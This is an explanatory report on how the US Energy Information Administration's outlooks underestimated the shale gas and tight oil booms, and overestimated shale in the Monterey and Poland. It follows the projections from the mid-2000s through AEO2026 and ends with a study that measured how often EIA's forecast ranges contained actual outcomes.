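Most of the new total came from INTEK, a consulting firm EIA had hired to assess 20 shales. INTEK used commercial databases of producing wells and information published by companies. For each shale, or part of a shale, it multiplied area, well density and recovery per well, as EIA had done for the Barnett in AEO2006, then reduced the result to allow for geological difficulties and for how little companies knew about some areas. But INTEK had data for far more places, and it treated the best-known part of a shale separately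 so that results from the richest spots would not inflate the whole estimate.

INTEK estimated 750 Tcf of undeveloped gas, including 410 Tcf in the Marcellus, 75 Tcf in the Haynesville and 43 Tcf in the Barnett. The Barnett figure is close to what EIA had assumed for the field in AEO2006, so nearly all of the increase since then came from other shales. The US Geological Survey had estimated in 2002 that the Marcellus held 0.8 to 3.7 Tcf of undiscovered recoverable gas.

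With the new resource estimate, EIA doubled its projection of shale output, as Greentech Media reported, and raised its projection of total gas output by about 20%. It also warned that most shale wells were only a few years old and that results within a single shale could vary by a factor of ten.

The warning proved justified a year later, when EIA cut its estimate of the shale resource to 482 Tcf and of the Marcellus to 141 Tcf in AEO2012. The agency explained that drilling in the Marcellus had accelerated and "there is far more information available today than a year ago", according to Industrial Info Resources, a market research firm. The new estimate used data through 2011 but excluded data from before 2008, when companies were drilling a different kind of well.

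EIA therefore cut its estimate of the gas in the ground by 42% in the same edition that raised projected output for 2013 by 1 Tcf. The two revisions are compatible, because even 482 Tcf was about twenty years of total US production at the time. Production over the next few years depended far more on the cost and yield of each well than on the size of the resource. The larger resource estimates of 2011 moved the projections in the right direction, but treating them as the explanation for the boom would wrongly imply that the 2012 cut should have slowed it.

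The projections for shale alone show how quickly events overtook the revisions.

| Edition | Projected shale gas output | Actual output reached about that level in |
|---|---|---|
| AEO2004 | 1.0 Tcf in 2015 | 2006 |
| AEO2008 | 2.2 Tcf in 2030 | 2009 |
| AEO2010 | 6 Tcf in 2035 | 2011 |
| AEO2011 | about 12 Tcf in 2035 | 2013 |
| AEO2013 | 14.2 Tcf in 2030 | 2015 |

Greentech Media reported that the AEO2011 figure was double the one in AEO2010. In AEO2018, EIA projected 26.9 Tcf of shale gas for 2030, twelve times its AEO2008 projection for that year.

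### Import terminals and power plants

AEO2005 projected that US gas consumption in 2025 would exceed production by 8.9 Tcf, which the country would have to import. Ten years later, EIA expected net exports of about 4 Tcf in 2025. At $5 per thousand cubic feet, that 13 Tcf change in the expected trade balance is worth $65 billion a year, most of it a gain for the United States. The losses fell on companies that had built facilities expecting gas to be scarce.

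LNG import terminals are the clearest example. Cheniere Energy, a Houston company, opened its Sabine Pass terminal in Louisiana in April 2008, and by 2009 it could receive about 4 Bcf/d, or 1.5 Tcf a year. The entire United States imported only about 0.4 Tcf of LNG in 2010. That year Cheniere began seeking permission to export gas from the same site. It kept using the terminal's storage tanks and docks, which preserved part of the original investment, but converting the site by adding plants to liquefy gas cost billions of dollars more. Cheniere shipped its first export cargo from the terminal in February 2016.

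Cheap gas also prevented the return to coal power that EIA had projected in AEO2006. EIA says in its 2026 review that low gas prices drove much of coal's decline in the mid-2010s and that environmental rules added to it in the 2020s. A company that started building a coal plant when gas cost $7 or $8 would have expected to compete with expensive gas for decades, but faced gas at $3 or $4 soon after the plant opened.

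In AEO2010, EIA also changed its assumptions to keep all 104 operating nuclear reactors running through 2035. It wrote that existing reactors had become more economic because gas prices were higher than in the 1990s, and it noted that no owner had announced plans to close one. But in 2012 Exelon, the largest US nuclear operator, dropped its plan for a new plant in Victoria County, Texas, citing low gas prices. The next year Dominion closed its Kewaunee reactor in Wisconsin, which was licensed to run until 2033, because it could not sell the electricity at a high enough price.

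## Tight oil, 2006 to 2015

US crude output declined from 1986 to 2008, when it averaged 5.0 mb/d. By 2015 it had reached 9.4 mb/d, and nearly all of the increase came from companies applying to oil the methods they had developed for shale gas. The oil boom started a few years after the gas boom, so forecasters had more warning, but they also failed to predict it.

### Why oil looked harder than gas

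*How an Enron cast-off became one of America's great oil companies*, a press profile of EOG Resources, quotes Mark Papa, the company's longtime head, on what the industry had believed: "Everyone had thought you couldn't get oil molecules through the shale." Oil molecules are larger than methane molecules, and the pores in shale are tiny.

Viscosity is probably the bigger obstacle. The conference abstract *Are Gas Shales Suitable Analogs for Oil Shale Exploration?* concludes that they are not, and reports that oil underground is about 100 times as viscous as gas. Under Darcy's law, flow is inversely proportional to viscosity, so oil needs rock about 100 times as permeable to flow at the same rate. Oil also has less pressure behind it, because it expands much less than gas as it leaves the rock.

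The higher value of oil made up for some of this. Suppose that gas in a deep shale takes up 1/250 of the volume it would at the surface, and that oil shrinks by 30% on the way up as dissolved gas escapes. One barrel of pore space then holds either 1.4 million Btu of gas or 0.7 barrels of saleable oil. At average 2005 prices of $8.70 per million Btu for gas and about $57 per barrel for crude, the oil was worth $40 and the gas $12. At 2010 prices of $4.40 and $79, the oil was worth $55 and the gas $6. An oil well with a hundredth of the flow of a gas well would therefore have earned about a thirtieth as much in 2005 and about an eleventh as much in 2010. Companies still needed better rock or better wells to make up the rest.

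### From the Bakken to the Permian

Companies started with a rock more permeable than shale. In 2000 they began drilling horizontal wells at Elm Coulee, a field in eastern Montana, into a thin layer of dolomite between the two shales of the Bakken formation. By 2006 the field produced about 50,000 barrels a day. The dolomite has an average permeability of around 0.04 millidarcies, about 400 times that of an ordinary shale, which more than makes up for oil being more viscous than gas. Elm Coulee therefore showed that fracturing could work for oil in a tight rock next to a shale, but gave little evidence that it could work in the shale itself.

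In late 2006 EOG had a success of its own in the Bakken, at what became the Parshall field in North Dakota. Parshall's oil also comes mostly from the layer between the shales, so the profile's claim that the discovery proved the doubters wrong is too generous. But the discovery led Papa to make a bold decision to look for oil instead of gas. He kept the discovery secret, and in October 2007 he warned a strategy meeting that shale had made gas too plentiful to stay profitable. Producers, he said, had "probably ruined the market for 20 years". He stuck to the plan even when gas rose to about $14 in 2008.

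Prices soon gave everyone else the same incentive. In 2005 crude oil cost only slightly more than gas for the same amount of energy, but by 2012 it cost almost six times as much. The number of US rigs drilling for gas fell from about 1,600 in September 2008 to a little over 300 in October 2014, while the number drilling for oil rose from about 400 to about 1,600, according to the weekly count by Baker Hughes, an oilfield services company. Gas output still grew, partly because tight oil wells also produce gas.

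The Eagle Ford Shale in south Texas was a better test of whether oil would flow from shale, because its source rock is also its reservoir. Companies began drilling it for gas in 2008. EOG leased land further north, where the rock is shallower and holds oil, and announced its results in April 2010. Two years later the Bakken and Eagle Ford together produced 1.23 mb/d, about half from each, according to Petroleum News' *EIA report* (2012).

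The Permian came last, although companies had drilled conventional wells there since the 1920s. It has several stacked oil-bearing layers, and horizontal drilling spread through them mainly after 2011. Bill Thomas, who succeeded Papa in 2013, did not expect it to overtake the Eagle Ford. *EOG Resources CEO Thomas on the future of domestic, unconventional oil* quotes him predicting slower growth in the Permian and adding, "There are not that many shales that are capable of producing oil." The Permian now supplies about half of US crude. Thomas misjudged the largest field even though he ran the company that had led the way into tight oil, so outsiders had little chance of getting the details right.

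Engineers were also still working out how the oil moved. In 2016 an EP Energy manager told JPT that the oil in a well's fractures would last only about a week and a half, so the rest had to come from the surrounding rock. JPT reported that companies were still leaving more than 90% of the oil in the ground. Companies had learned which wells worked by drilling them, long before anyone had a good physical model.

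### What EIA projected

The table shows EIA's crude oil projections from three editions.

| Crude output, mb/d | Reference case, 2015 | Reference case, 2020 | Reference case, 2030 | Highest case | Actual output passed the highest case in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEO2008 | 6.16 | 6.23 | 5.59 | 6.53 in 2020 (rapid technology) | 2013 |
| AEO2010 | below 8 | below 8 | below 8 | below 10 in every year | 2018 at the latest |
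| AEO2012 | 6.15 | 6.70 | 6.37 | 7.8 in 2035 (larger resources) | 2014 |
| Actual | 9.4 | 11.3 | | 13.9 in 2026 (estimate) | |

The AEO2010 entries are upper limits, taken from the ends of the axes on EIA's charts.

AEO2008 and AEO2012 projected almost exactly the same oil output for 2015, though tight oil had started to grow in the four years between them. Both were about 35% too low. That is an especially large error for AEO2012, which was projecting only three years ahead. Actual output passed its 2015 figure in 2012, the year EIA published it.

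EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2008* (2008) attributed most of the growth it projected to deepwater wells in the Gulf of Mexico and to injecting carbon dioxide into old fields. It projected that output from carbon dioxide injection would rise from 0.35 mb/d in 2006 to 1.3 mb/d in 2030, while other onshore output in the lower 48 states would decline slowly.

EIA's projection for 2030 was the most optimistic of the three at 5.6 mb/d, compared with 3.6 from Deutsche Bank and 3.3 from the consultancy Global Insight. Deutsche Bank expected imports to supply 74% of US petroleum demand that year. Adam Sieminski, who emailed the bank's figures to EIA, later became head of the agency and presented its much higher projections.

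In the AEO2008 price cases, US output in 2020 is also almost the same at very different oil prices, at 6.35 mb/d with oil at $39 a barrel and 6.31 mb/d with oil at $102. EIA had assumed a smaller oil resource in the high-price case, as in AEO2006, and this offset the effect of the higher price. By 2030, however, the high price raises crude output by 0.8 mb/d over the reference case and also brings in 1.5 mb/d of fuel from coal, gas and oil shale.

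In AEO2010, EIA credited horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing with helping to reverse the long decline in US crude output, but still expected future growth to come mainly from deep water and carbon dioxide injection. AEO2010 mentions the Bakken in a single sentence, alongside oil shale. EIA expected oil shale to enter commercial production in 2023 and supply 1.7% of US liquid fuels, or nearly 0.4 mb/d, by 2035.

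Shorter-term forecasts also missed the upturn. In early 2011, EIA told the Senate energy committee that it expected total oil supply from countries outside OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, to grow by less than 0.1 mb/d a year through 2012. US crude output alone grew by 0.8 mb/d in 2012, according to an estimate reported in *EIA projects US production at 6.4M bpd* (Nelson, 2012).

By AEO2012, EIA was modeling tight oil separately. Petroleum News noted that the reference case had eight major tight oil areas reaching 1.23 mb/d in 2035, the amount the Bakken and Eagle Ford alone had produced that April. Companies and industry groups were predicting 1 to 2 mb/d from the Bakken by itself. EIA knew that recovery per well was the largest uncertainty in its resource estimates and ran several cases to test it. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2012* (2012) gave a range of 0.7 to 2.8 mb/d for tight oil output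 in 2035 across those cases.

EIA underestimated the boom even though it assumed a high oil price. For 2015, it projected a price of $118 a barrel at the well, in 2010 dollars. The actual price was less than half of that, yet output was more than 50% above the projection. Nelson (2012) reported in *EIA 2012 has wide crude price variations* that EIA's price cases for 2035 ranged widely, from $62 to $200 a barrel.

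In December 2012 EIA published two forecasts that were hard to reconcile. In its short-term outlook, Nelson reported, EIA forecast that crude output would average 7.1 mb/d in 2013. In AEO2013 it projected 7.5 mb/d for 2019, but output reached that level in 2013.

### Peak oil and import dependence

EPRINC's *Why Publish an Article from 2006?*, an introduction to a reprinted article by the analyst Richard Nehring, recalls the conventional wisdom of that time: the United States could not "drill its way out of an energy crisis". EPRINC, an energy research foundation in Washington, traces part of this belief to a method that the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert developed in the 1950s. Its usual form is

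P = r · Q · (1 − Q / U)

where P is yearly output, Q the oil produced so far, U the total that the region will ever produce, and r the initial growth rate. Output peaks when Q reaches half of U, then falls as fast as it rose. In 1956 Hubbert predicted that US output would peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970, at 9.6 mb/d, which gave the method great authority.

The method's weakness is that it treats U as fixed. Suppose a region has produced 90% of U, so the term in brackets is 0.1. If a new technique then doubles U, the term becomes 0.55, and the formula gives 5.5 times as much output from the same region. Real output would take years to respond, but the example shows that a good fit to past production is little help in predicting the effect of a new technique. US oil output passed its 1970 peak in 2018.

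The best-known official warning was *Peaking of World Oil Production* (2005), a report for the Department of Energy by Robert Hirsch and two colleagues. They did not commit to a date for the world peak. Their main argument was that the world could avoid a shortage if governments began a crash program of fuel-saving vehicles and substitute fuels twenty years before the peak, but would face one lasting more than two decades if they waited until the peak arrived. They also cited US natural gas as a warning, because optimistic forecasts had recently given way to scarcity. Within a few years, however, gas was abundant and the pessimistic forecasts had proved wrong.

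In 1980 Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a crash program to support production of at least 2 million barrels a day of oil substitutes, such as fuel from coal, by 1992. EPRINC writes that the corporation spent about $960 million on four projects before Congress abolished it in 1986, and that none of the projects survives.

Peak-oil writers were largely right about conventional fields. BIC Magazine's *EIA forecasts higher oil production growth in new report* puts tight oil at 35% of US output of 6.5 mb/d in 2012, leaving 4.2 mb/d from all other sources. Total output had been 5.0 mb/d in 2008, and only a small part of that was tight oil. Conventional production had therefore not recovered despite several years of high prices. The International Energy Agency concluded in 2010 that world output of conventional crude had probably peaked in 2006. But peak-oil writers wrongly assumed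 that conventional fields would keep supplying nearly all US oil, an assumption also built into EIA's model.

EIA did expect the US to rely less on imports, which met 60% of its demand for liquid fuels in 2006. AEO2008 projected a share of 54% for 2030, AEO2010 projected 45% for 2035, and AEO2012 projected 36% for 2035. Much of the early revision came from lower projected demand. *EIA forecast for slowed energy growth* (Nelson, 2008) reported that AEO2009 was the first edition in over twenty years to project almost no growth in US oil use, because of stricter fuel economy rules, biofuels and higher prices. Even in AEO2010's high price case, the US imported 30% of its liquid fuels in 2035, but the country became a net exporter of petroleum in 2020.

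Refiners had also planned for imports. AEO2010 describes expansions that would add 0.5 mb/d of refining capacity by the end of 2012, some of it designed for heavy, low-quality crude. Tight oil is light, so it was a poor match for the capacity designed for heavy crude.

### The price war and the end of the export ban

By 2014 tight oil production was large enough to affect the world price. Crude fell from over $100 a barrel in June to below $80 in November, and many traders expected OPEC to cut output to support the price. On November 27 OPEC decided to keep its production target at 30 mb/d. Saudi Arabia argued that producers with higher costs should cut instead. In AEO2008, EIA had already assumed that OPEC would defend its market share, raising output enough to keep about 40% of the world market, but the competition from tight oil was new.

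US crude fell to about $26 a barrel in February 2016. The number of rigs drilling for oil dropped 80% from its peak, and more than 100 North American producers went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. But US output fell only about 10%, from about 9.6 mb/d in the spring of 2015 to about 8.6 mb/d in the late summer of 2016. That November, OPEC agreed to cut its own production.

Lower costs explain much of the industry's survival. An onshore well cost 25 to 30% less in 2015 than in 2012, according to a study commissioned by EIA. The average oil price fell by 48% over the same period, from $94 to $49. Because the break-even price is proportional to a well's cost divided by its output, a typical well would have needed to produce about 40% more oil to be as profitable as before. Companies raised output per well partly by drilling longer wells and using more sand, and partly by no longer drilling their poorer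 sites. Contractors short of work also cut their prices. Some of the savings were therefore temporary, and the industry survived partly because lenders and shareholders absorbed losses.

In December 2015 Congress repealed the restrictions that had blocked most crude exports since the 1970s. The repeal came too late to explain the growth up to 2015, but it mattered afterwards because US refineries could process only a limited amount of light oil. Crude exports rose from about 0.5 mb/d in 2015 to 3 mb/d in 2019. EIA says the repeal and growing demand from foreign refineries let exports rise faster than it had projected.

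### Whether oil was a second failure

By 2009 shale gas was a clear precedent, and Papa had acted on it two years earlier. EIA had some good reasons to be more cautious. Oil is harder to move through tight rock than gas, and the only large success so far was in the Bakken, where the producing layer is unusually permeable. In 2008 the US Geological Survey estimated that companies could recover about 3.65 billion barrels from the Bakken with existing techniques. That was 25 times its 1995 estimate, but would last only ten years at 1 mb/d. To project several million barrels a day in its central case, EIA would have had to assume success in other fields that nobody had yet shown could produce much oil.

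These reasons justify a cautious reference case in AEO2010, but EIA should still have included a side case in which tight oil grew as shale gas had, since it named the shared technology in its own text.

AEO2012 is harder to defend, because by then the Eagle Ford had shown that the method worked outside the Bakken. A rough calculation from the gas record would have justified a wider range. Shale gas output grew by about 4 Tcf between 2007 and 2010, the energy equivalent of about 2 mb/d of oil. If tight oil grew by the same amount over the three years after 2010, total crude output would rise from 5.5 to 7.5 mb/d by 2013. That this matches actual 2013 output is partly luck, and an analyst in 2012 could reasonably have called that growth unlikely. But EIA's most favourable resource case projected only 7.8 mb/d in 2035. Its upper limit for tight oil in 2035, 2.8 mb/d from eight areas, was not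 much above the 2.3 mb/d that all tight formations produced in 2012, and well below the 4.9 mb/d they produced in 2015.

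## Wider ranges and new errors, 2012 to 2026

US companies were producing more than 3 mb/d of tight oil in the second half of 2013, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2014* (2014). That was already above AEO2012's highest case for 2035. EIA has since regularly included high and low oil and gas supply cases in the outlook, and the gap between them has grown. US output still overtook several of the high cases. In California and Poland, by contrast, companies produced far less from shale than analysts had expected.

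### What the high and low cases assume

The most important assumption in these cases is recovery per well. In AEO2012, EIA lowered it by 50% for every shale gas and tight oil well in one case and raised it by 50% in another. The high resource case combined the higher recovery with a uniform eight wells per square mile, which meant closer drilling in about half of the shale gas fields.

| AEO2012 case | Unproved shale gas, Tcf | Unproved tight oil, billion barrels | Shale gas output in 2035, Tcf | Henry Hub price in 2035, 2010 $ |
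|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low recovery per well | 241 | 17 | 9.7 | 8.26 |
| Reference | 482 | 33 | 13.6 | 7.37 |
| High recovery per well | 723 | 50 | 16.0 | 5.99 |
| High resource | 1,091 | 89 | 20.5 | 4.25 |

EIA varied well yields by 50 percent in both directions, but the effects on cost are unequal. Halving a well's yield doubles the cost of each unit of gas, while raising it by half cuts that cost by only a third. The high recovery case therefore allowed for slightly less than one more improvement the size of slickwater fracturing in 25 years. EIA's *Projected natural gas prices depend on shale gas resource economics* (2012) describes the higher yield as nearly halving the cost, which would also require cheaper wells.

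Assuming that wells could be drilled closer together raised the resource estimate far more than projected yearly output, because companies can drill only so many wells a year. EIA calculated that developing all US shale gas and tight oil would take more than 630,000 new wells, or 17 years of drilling at the 2010 rate. In the high resource case, the Bakken holds 39.3 billion barrels instead of 5.4 billion, over seven times as much, but its output only roughly doubles, to a little over 1 mb/d from 2021 onward. The Bakken actually reached 1 mb/d in 2014.

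EIA was more willing to consider the possibility of extra oil and gas in the ground than a sudden improvement in technique. In the talk *Emerging Oil & Gas Supplies*, Staub (2012), who headed EIA's exploration and production team, showed how horizontal wells had replaced vertical ones in the Barnett between 2003 and 2007. Staub stated on the next slide that EIA "does not anticipate step changes in technology applications". But Staub also warned that production data gives only a "rearview mirror perspective", and asked whether EIA's estimates might be too low.

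EIA made its high case more optimistic in AEO2014. *Tight oil-driven production growth reduces need for U.S. oil imports* (EIA, 2014) explains that the case assumed 50% more recovery per well and half as much land per well. Together, these changes would triple the resource in a given area if closely spaced wells did not take oil from each other, but EIA allowed for some of that interference. It also raised recovery by 1% a year, or 28% over 25 years, and added tight oil formations that the reference case left out.

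By AEO2018, EIA had also built some learning into its model. According to Van Wagener's *Oil and Natural Gas Resources and Technology* (2018), recovery per well in the model rises by 1% a year in areas that companies are already developing. In undeveloped areas it rises by 3% a year, and by 6% while companies are starting to drill there, because they learn the most then. This partly corrected the old model's assumption that technology improves with time, regardless of how much companies drill.

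The new rates were still slow compared with the best-known example, the Eagle Ford. Van Wagener reports that average recovery from a horizontal oil well there rose from about 50,000 barrels in 2008 to more than 200,000 in 2014, or about 26% a year. That is more than four times the fastest rate in the model, though it overstates technical progress because some of the increase came as drilling moved to better counties.

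### Which editions failed

Until 2026, EIA's published reviews of its own accuracy concentrated on reference cases. The retrospective it released in March 2026 also covers the side cases and includes a data file going back to 2005. EIA found that gas output in some years "exceeded projections in the High Oil and Gas Supply (HOGS) case". For oil, EIA writes that the high and low cases "generally bounded actual outcomes", but that even projections assuming more resources and faster progress "underestimated the rapid production growth".

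Those two statements about oil make sense together if some editions failed and others did not, but they are hard to reconcile for any single edition. The table compares high cases from five editions with what happened.

| Edition | Projection in the high case | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| AEO2012, gas | 34.1 Tcf in 2035 | Passed that level in 2021 |
| AEO2012, crude | 7.8 mb/d in 2035 | Passed that level in 2014 |
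| AEO2013, crude | About 10 mb/d from 2020 to 2040 | 11.3 mb/d in 2020, 13.7 in 2025 |
| AEO2014, crude | 11.3 mb/d in 2019 | 12.3 mb/d in 2019 |
| AEO2014, crude | 13.3 mb/d in the mid-2030s | Passed that level in 2025 |
| AEO2018, crude | 19.1 mb/d in 2050 | 13.9 mb/d in 2026 (estimate) |
| AEO2021, crude | 17.6 mb/d in 2030 | 13.9 mb/d in 2026 (estimate) |
| AEO2021, gas | 43.4 Tcf in 2030 | 41 Tcf in 2026 (estimate) |

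The AEO2013 row comes from EIA's *U.S. crude oil production could reach 10 million barrels per day*. The AEO2021 figures come from tables that EIA issued under the page title *Annual Energy Outlook 2020*, and are converted from heat units at 5.7 million Btu per barrel and 1,037 Btu per cubic foot.

The ranges in the 2012 to 2014 editions failed to contain actual output, while oil output has so far stayed well within the ranges in later editions. AEO2014 is the most telling failure because its high case was published only five years before its target year and combined several favourable assumptions. Output still exceeded that case by 1 mb/d, despite the price war in between.

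EIA's high cases for petroleum trade improved in the same way. In AEO2013, EIA projected that the United States would still import 7% of its liquid fuels in 2040, even if oil was abundant. In the AEO2014 high case, net imports fell to about zero between 2035 and 2040. In the AEO2018 high case, the country became a net exporter in 2021, a year later than it actually did.

Gas output has stayed within the AEO2021 range, but closer to its upper edge. Estimated output in 2026 is below the high case for 2030 but above the reference case for 2040, which was about 40 Tcf. A planner who relied on the reference case would have expected this level of output about fourteen years too late.

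### The warnings that shale was overrated

While EIA was raising its projections, a small group of critics argued that they were already much too high. The most detailed work came from David Hughes, a Canadian geoscientist. In *Drill Baby Drill*, Hughes (2013) went field by field through data on 65,000 wells in 31 shale formations. He found that shale gas output had been flat since December 2011 and that production was falling in several of the five fields that supplied 80% of it. Because the wells declined quickly, companies had to drill more than 7,000 new ones a year, at a cost of $42 billion, to keep output from falling.

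EIA agreed that the declines were steep. In its AEO2012 figures, a typical Haynesville well produces 95% of its lifetime gas in the first four years. The disagreement was about how long companies could keep finding good places to drill.

In *Drilling Deeper* (2016), first issued in 2014, Hughes forecast that tight oil output from the major fields would peak before 2020, and that shale gas output from the top seven fields probably would too. He expected the Bakken and Eagle Ford to produce 28% less oil between 2013 and 2040 than in EIA's reference case, and their output rate in 2040 to be less than a tenth of what EIA projected. He considered EIA's projections for most other tight oil fields "highly optimistic".

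Hughes was right about the timing of the peaks in the two fields he studied most closely, though his figures for 2040 can't be checked yet. Eagle Ford oil output peaked in 2015 and Bakken output in late 2019, and neither has returned to its peak. But total tight oil output kept rising because of the Permian. Hughes had made an exception for major new discoveries, but the Permian was an old oil region, and its output grew because companies changed how they drilled it.

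He was further off on gas. Output was indeed flat in 2012, when prices were very low, but growth resumed. The Haynesville later recovered and passed its old peak. By 2025, the eastern region that includes the Marcellus was producing 37 Bcf/d, about a third of the national total.

Kjell Aleklett, a Swedish physicist prominent among peak-oil researchers, also publicly expressed doubts about shale in 2013. Since then, US crude output has risen by about 85% and gas output by about 70%.

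The critics thus moved expectations in the wrong direction. The AEO2014 reference case had crude output peaking at 9.6 mb/d before 2020. Hughes thought this too optimistic, but it turned out to be more than a fifth too low for 2019. EIA has since come to rely on part of his argument: good drilling sites run out, and wells placed too close together take oil from each other. Van Wagener found that average recovery per well in the Eagle Ford fell a little after 2014 for that reason. Hughes mistakenly expected this effect to outweigh better technique nationwide within about five years.

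### The Monterey Shale

Hughes had a clear success in California. In 2011 INTEK, the consulting firm behind EIA's larger shale gas estimate, put the recoverable oil in the Monterey Shale at 15.4 billion barrels, nearly two-thirds of all the shale oil it counted in the United States. The calculation was the usual one:

1,752 square miles × 16 wells per square mile × 550,000 barrels per well = 15.4 billion barrels

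The area and the spacing were ordinary guesses, but the yield per well was based on almost no data, because companies had hardly any successful fractured wells in the Monterey to measure. Even in the Eagle Ford, after thousands of wells and years of improvement, the average yield per well in 2014 was less than half the 550,000 barrels assumed for the Monterey.

AEO2012 used a slightly lower figure for the Monterey, 13.7 billion barrels, or about 40% of EIA's total for unproved tight oil. An industry-funded study at the University of Southern California later projected up to 2.8 million new jobs in the state. In December 2013 Hughes published a report arguing, from records of existing wells, that the assumed yields were far too high. In May 2014 EIA cut its estimate by about 96%, to 0.6 billion barrels.

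Geology explains much of the difference. The Bakken and Eagle Ford lie in fairly even layers, so a good well is some evidence that the land next to it will also produce well. Earth movements have folded and broken the Monterey, and much of its oil escaped long ago into conventional fields, which companies have been pumping for over a century.

The Monterey cut removed more oil from the resource estimate than EIA then attributed to the whole Bakken, yet national output rose by more than 1 mb/d that year. The resource estimates were therefore too high in some places and too low in others. The overestimate affected the projections far less because EIA had expected little near-term output from the Monterey and companies were not drilling there.

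### Poland and other countries

Outside the United States, analysts often had no production data. In a survey that EIA published in 2011, Advanced Resources International, the consultancy that had helped design EIA's gas model, estimated Poland's recoverable shale gas at 187 Tcf. That was the largest estimate for any country in Europe and equal to about 300 years of Polish consumption. The consultants had calculated it from the thickness and properties of the rock and an assumed share of the gas that companies could extract.

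Poland bought most of its gas from Russia, so it had strong reasons to hope for shale gas of its own. The government issued over a hundred exploration licences, and Donald Tusk, then prime minister, spoke of commercial production by 2014. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and several smaller companies came to drill.

In March 2012, the Polish Geological Institute used records from old wells to make its own estimate, most likely 12 to 27 Tcf. ExxonMobil left that summer after two disappointing wells. EIA's next survey, in 2013, still gave 148 Tcf. Chevron gave up in early 2015 and ConocoPhillips a few months later. Companies had drilled about 70 wells in all, and none produced gas at a commercial rate.

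The Polish shale is deeper than the Barnett and contains more clay, which makes it harder to fracture, and each well cost considerably more than in Texas. Landowners had no share in the gas, and Poland had no large drilling industry to bring costs down. It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered. Seventy wells is also a small trial by American standards, since Mitchell Energy had drilled more than that in the Barnett before it found slickwater. Companies stopped drilling in Poland just as world oil and gas prices fell, but the early wells had given them little reason to continue. In 2018 Poland's state gas company signed a 24-year contract to buy LNG from Cheniere, which had originally built its first US terminal to import LNG.

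China did better but fell well short of its plans. In 2012 the government set a goal of 60 to 100 billion cubic metres of shale gas a year by 2020, or 2.1 to 3.5 Tcf. It later halved the lower end of that target, but companies produced only about 20 billion cubic metres in 2020. The clearest success outside North America has been Argentina's Vaca Muerta formation, which now supplies more than half of the country's oil.

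Official estimates of shale were too low during the American boom, but anyone who expected the same in Poland would have been badly wrong. US projections had underestimated fields where companies were already drilling profitable wells and improving them, whereas the Monterey and Polish estimates assumed such wells before anyone had drilled them.

### AEO2026 and the war

In the foreword to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* (2026), the agency's head, Tristan Abbey, describes the outlook as "a product suite for alternative futures analysis, not a set of predictions". Its 11 scenarios are the renamed reference case and ten side cases. EIA says it renamed the reference case because readers had often mistaken it for the agency's preferred forecast, but it still constructs the case the same way.

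By contrast, the range between the supply cases is much wider than it used to be. The table compares the lowest and highest supply-side projections in four editions, each 25 or 30 years ahead.

| Edition and year projected | Gas output, Tcf | Highest ÷ lowest | Crude output, mb/d | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEO2006, for 2030 | 18.8 to 24.4 | 1.3 | 4.2 to 5.2 | 1.2 |
| AEO2012, for 2035 | 26.1 to 34.1 | 1.3 | – | – |
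| AEO2021, for 2050 | 29.5 to 53.5 | 1.8 | 8.6 to 18.0 | 2.1 |
| AEO2026, for 2050 | 30 to 64 | 2.1 | 6.4 to 18.7 | 2.9 |

In AEO2012, after the largest surprise in its history, EIA projected far more gas than in AEO2006, but its range was no wider in proportion. EIA widened the range later, and in AEO2026 gas stays below $3 per million Btu with high supply and costs more than $10 with low supply. In the low-supply case, more than half of the LNG export capacity is also idle after 2030, and by 2050 the United States again has net petroleum imports, of 8.3 mb/d.

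In most of the other cases, crude output dips in the early 2030s and is still below its 2025 level in 2050. One reason is that EIA assumes companies will use up their best land and move to places where wells cost more or yield less, the problem Hughes emphasized. The other is that EIA projected Brent crude, the international benchmark, would stay below $70 a barrel through 2030, in 2025 dollars.

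EIA still varies most assumptions one at a time. The only combination case combines two regulatory changes, so no scenario pairs plentiful gas with the exponential growth in AI servers that EIA assumes in its High Electricity Demand case. AEO2026 also has no high or low oil price case, although the retrospective published a month earlier lists both among the outlook's core cases. The omission was badly timed, because EIA had fixed its assumptions about laws and events in December 2025, and war had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz by the time it published the outlook in April.

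Comparing EIA's short-term forecasts from March (EIA, 2026), when the conflict had just begun, with those in its October outlook shows how much changed.

| | 2026, forecast in March | 2026, forecast in October | 2027, forecast in March | 2027, forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brent crude, $ per barrel | 79 | 96 | 64 | 84 |
| US crude output, mb/d | 13.6 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.3 |
| Henry Hub gas, $ per million Btu | 3.76 | 3.48 | 3.85 | 3.16 |
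| US LNG exports, Bcf/d | 17 | 18 | 18 | 19 |

At the worst point, in May, Middle Eastern producers had shut in 10.9 mb/d of crude. In September, attacks shut down a Saudi pipeline that had been carrying more than 5 mb/d around the strait, and Brent briefly reached $131. A price spike of a year or two does not necessarily make a projection for 2050 wrong, but this one shows that the 11 scenarios left out a risk that mattered within weeks. The effect on US supply looks modest so far. Between March and October, EIA raised its 2027 oil price forecast by 31% but its forecast of US crude output by less than 4%.

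The forecast for gas output moved further, even though the gas price fell. In March EIA expected 109.5 Bcf/d in 2026 and 112.3 Bcf/d in 2027, according to Reuters' *US natgas output to hit record high in 2026, while demand declines* (2026). By November it had raised the 2026 figure to 113.0 Bcf/d, above its March forecast for 2027.

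## How badly the ranges failed when measured

In its 2026 review, EIA described in words how its high and low cases had compared with actual output. Kaack, Apt and colleagues had already quantified the comparison, for many kinds of energy quantities, in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017). On average, the range spanned by EIA's cases contained the actual value 13.7% of the time, or about one time in seven.

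### The coverage test

The researchers used 18 quantities, including the output and consumption of oil, gas and coal, the prices of those fuels with and without inflation, the price and sales of electricity, and energy use in total, in homes, in commercial buildings and in transport. For each edition from AEO2003 to AEO2014, they took the highest and lowest value that any case gave for each year, even if the cases that gave those values changed from year to year. They left out AEO2009 because EIA had updated the reference case that year without updating the side cases.

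They compared these envelopes with actual values up to 2015 and averaged the results for horizons of two to nine years, counted from the year before each edition came out. This gave 62 comparisons for each quantity and about 1,100 in total. In a normal distribution, a range of one standard deviation either side of the centre should cover 68% of outcomes, and a range of two should cover 95%.

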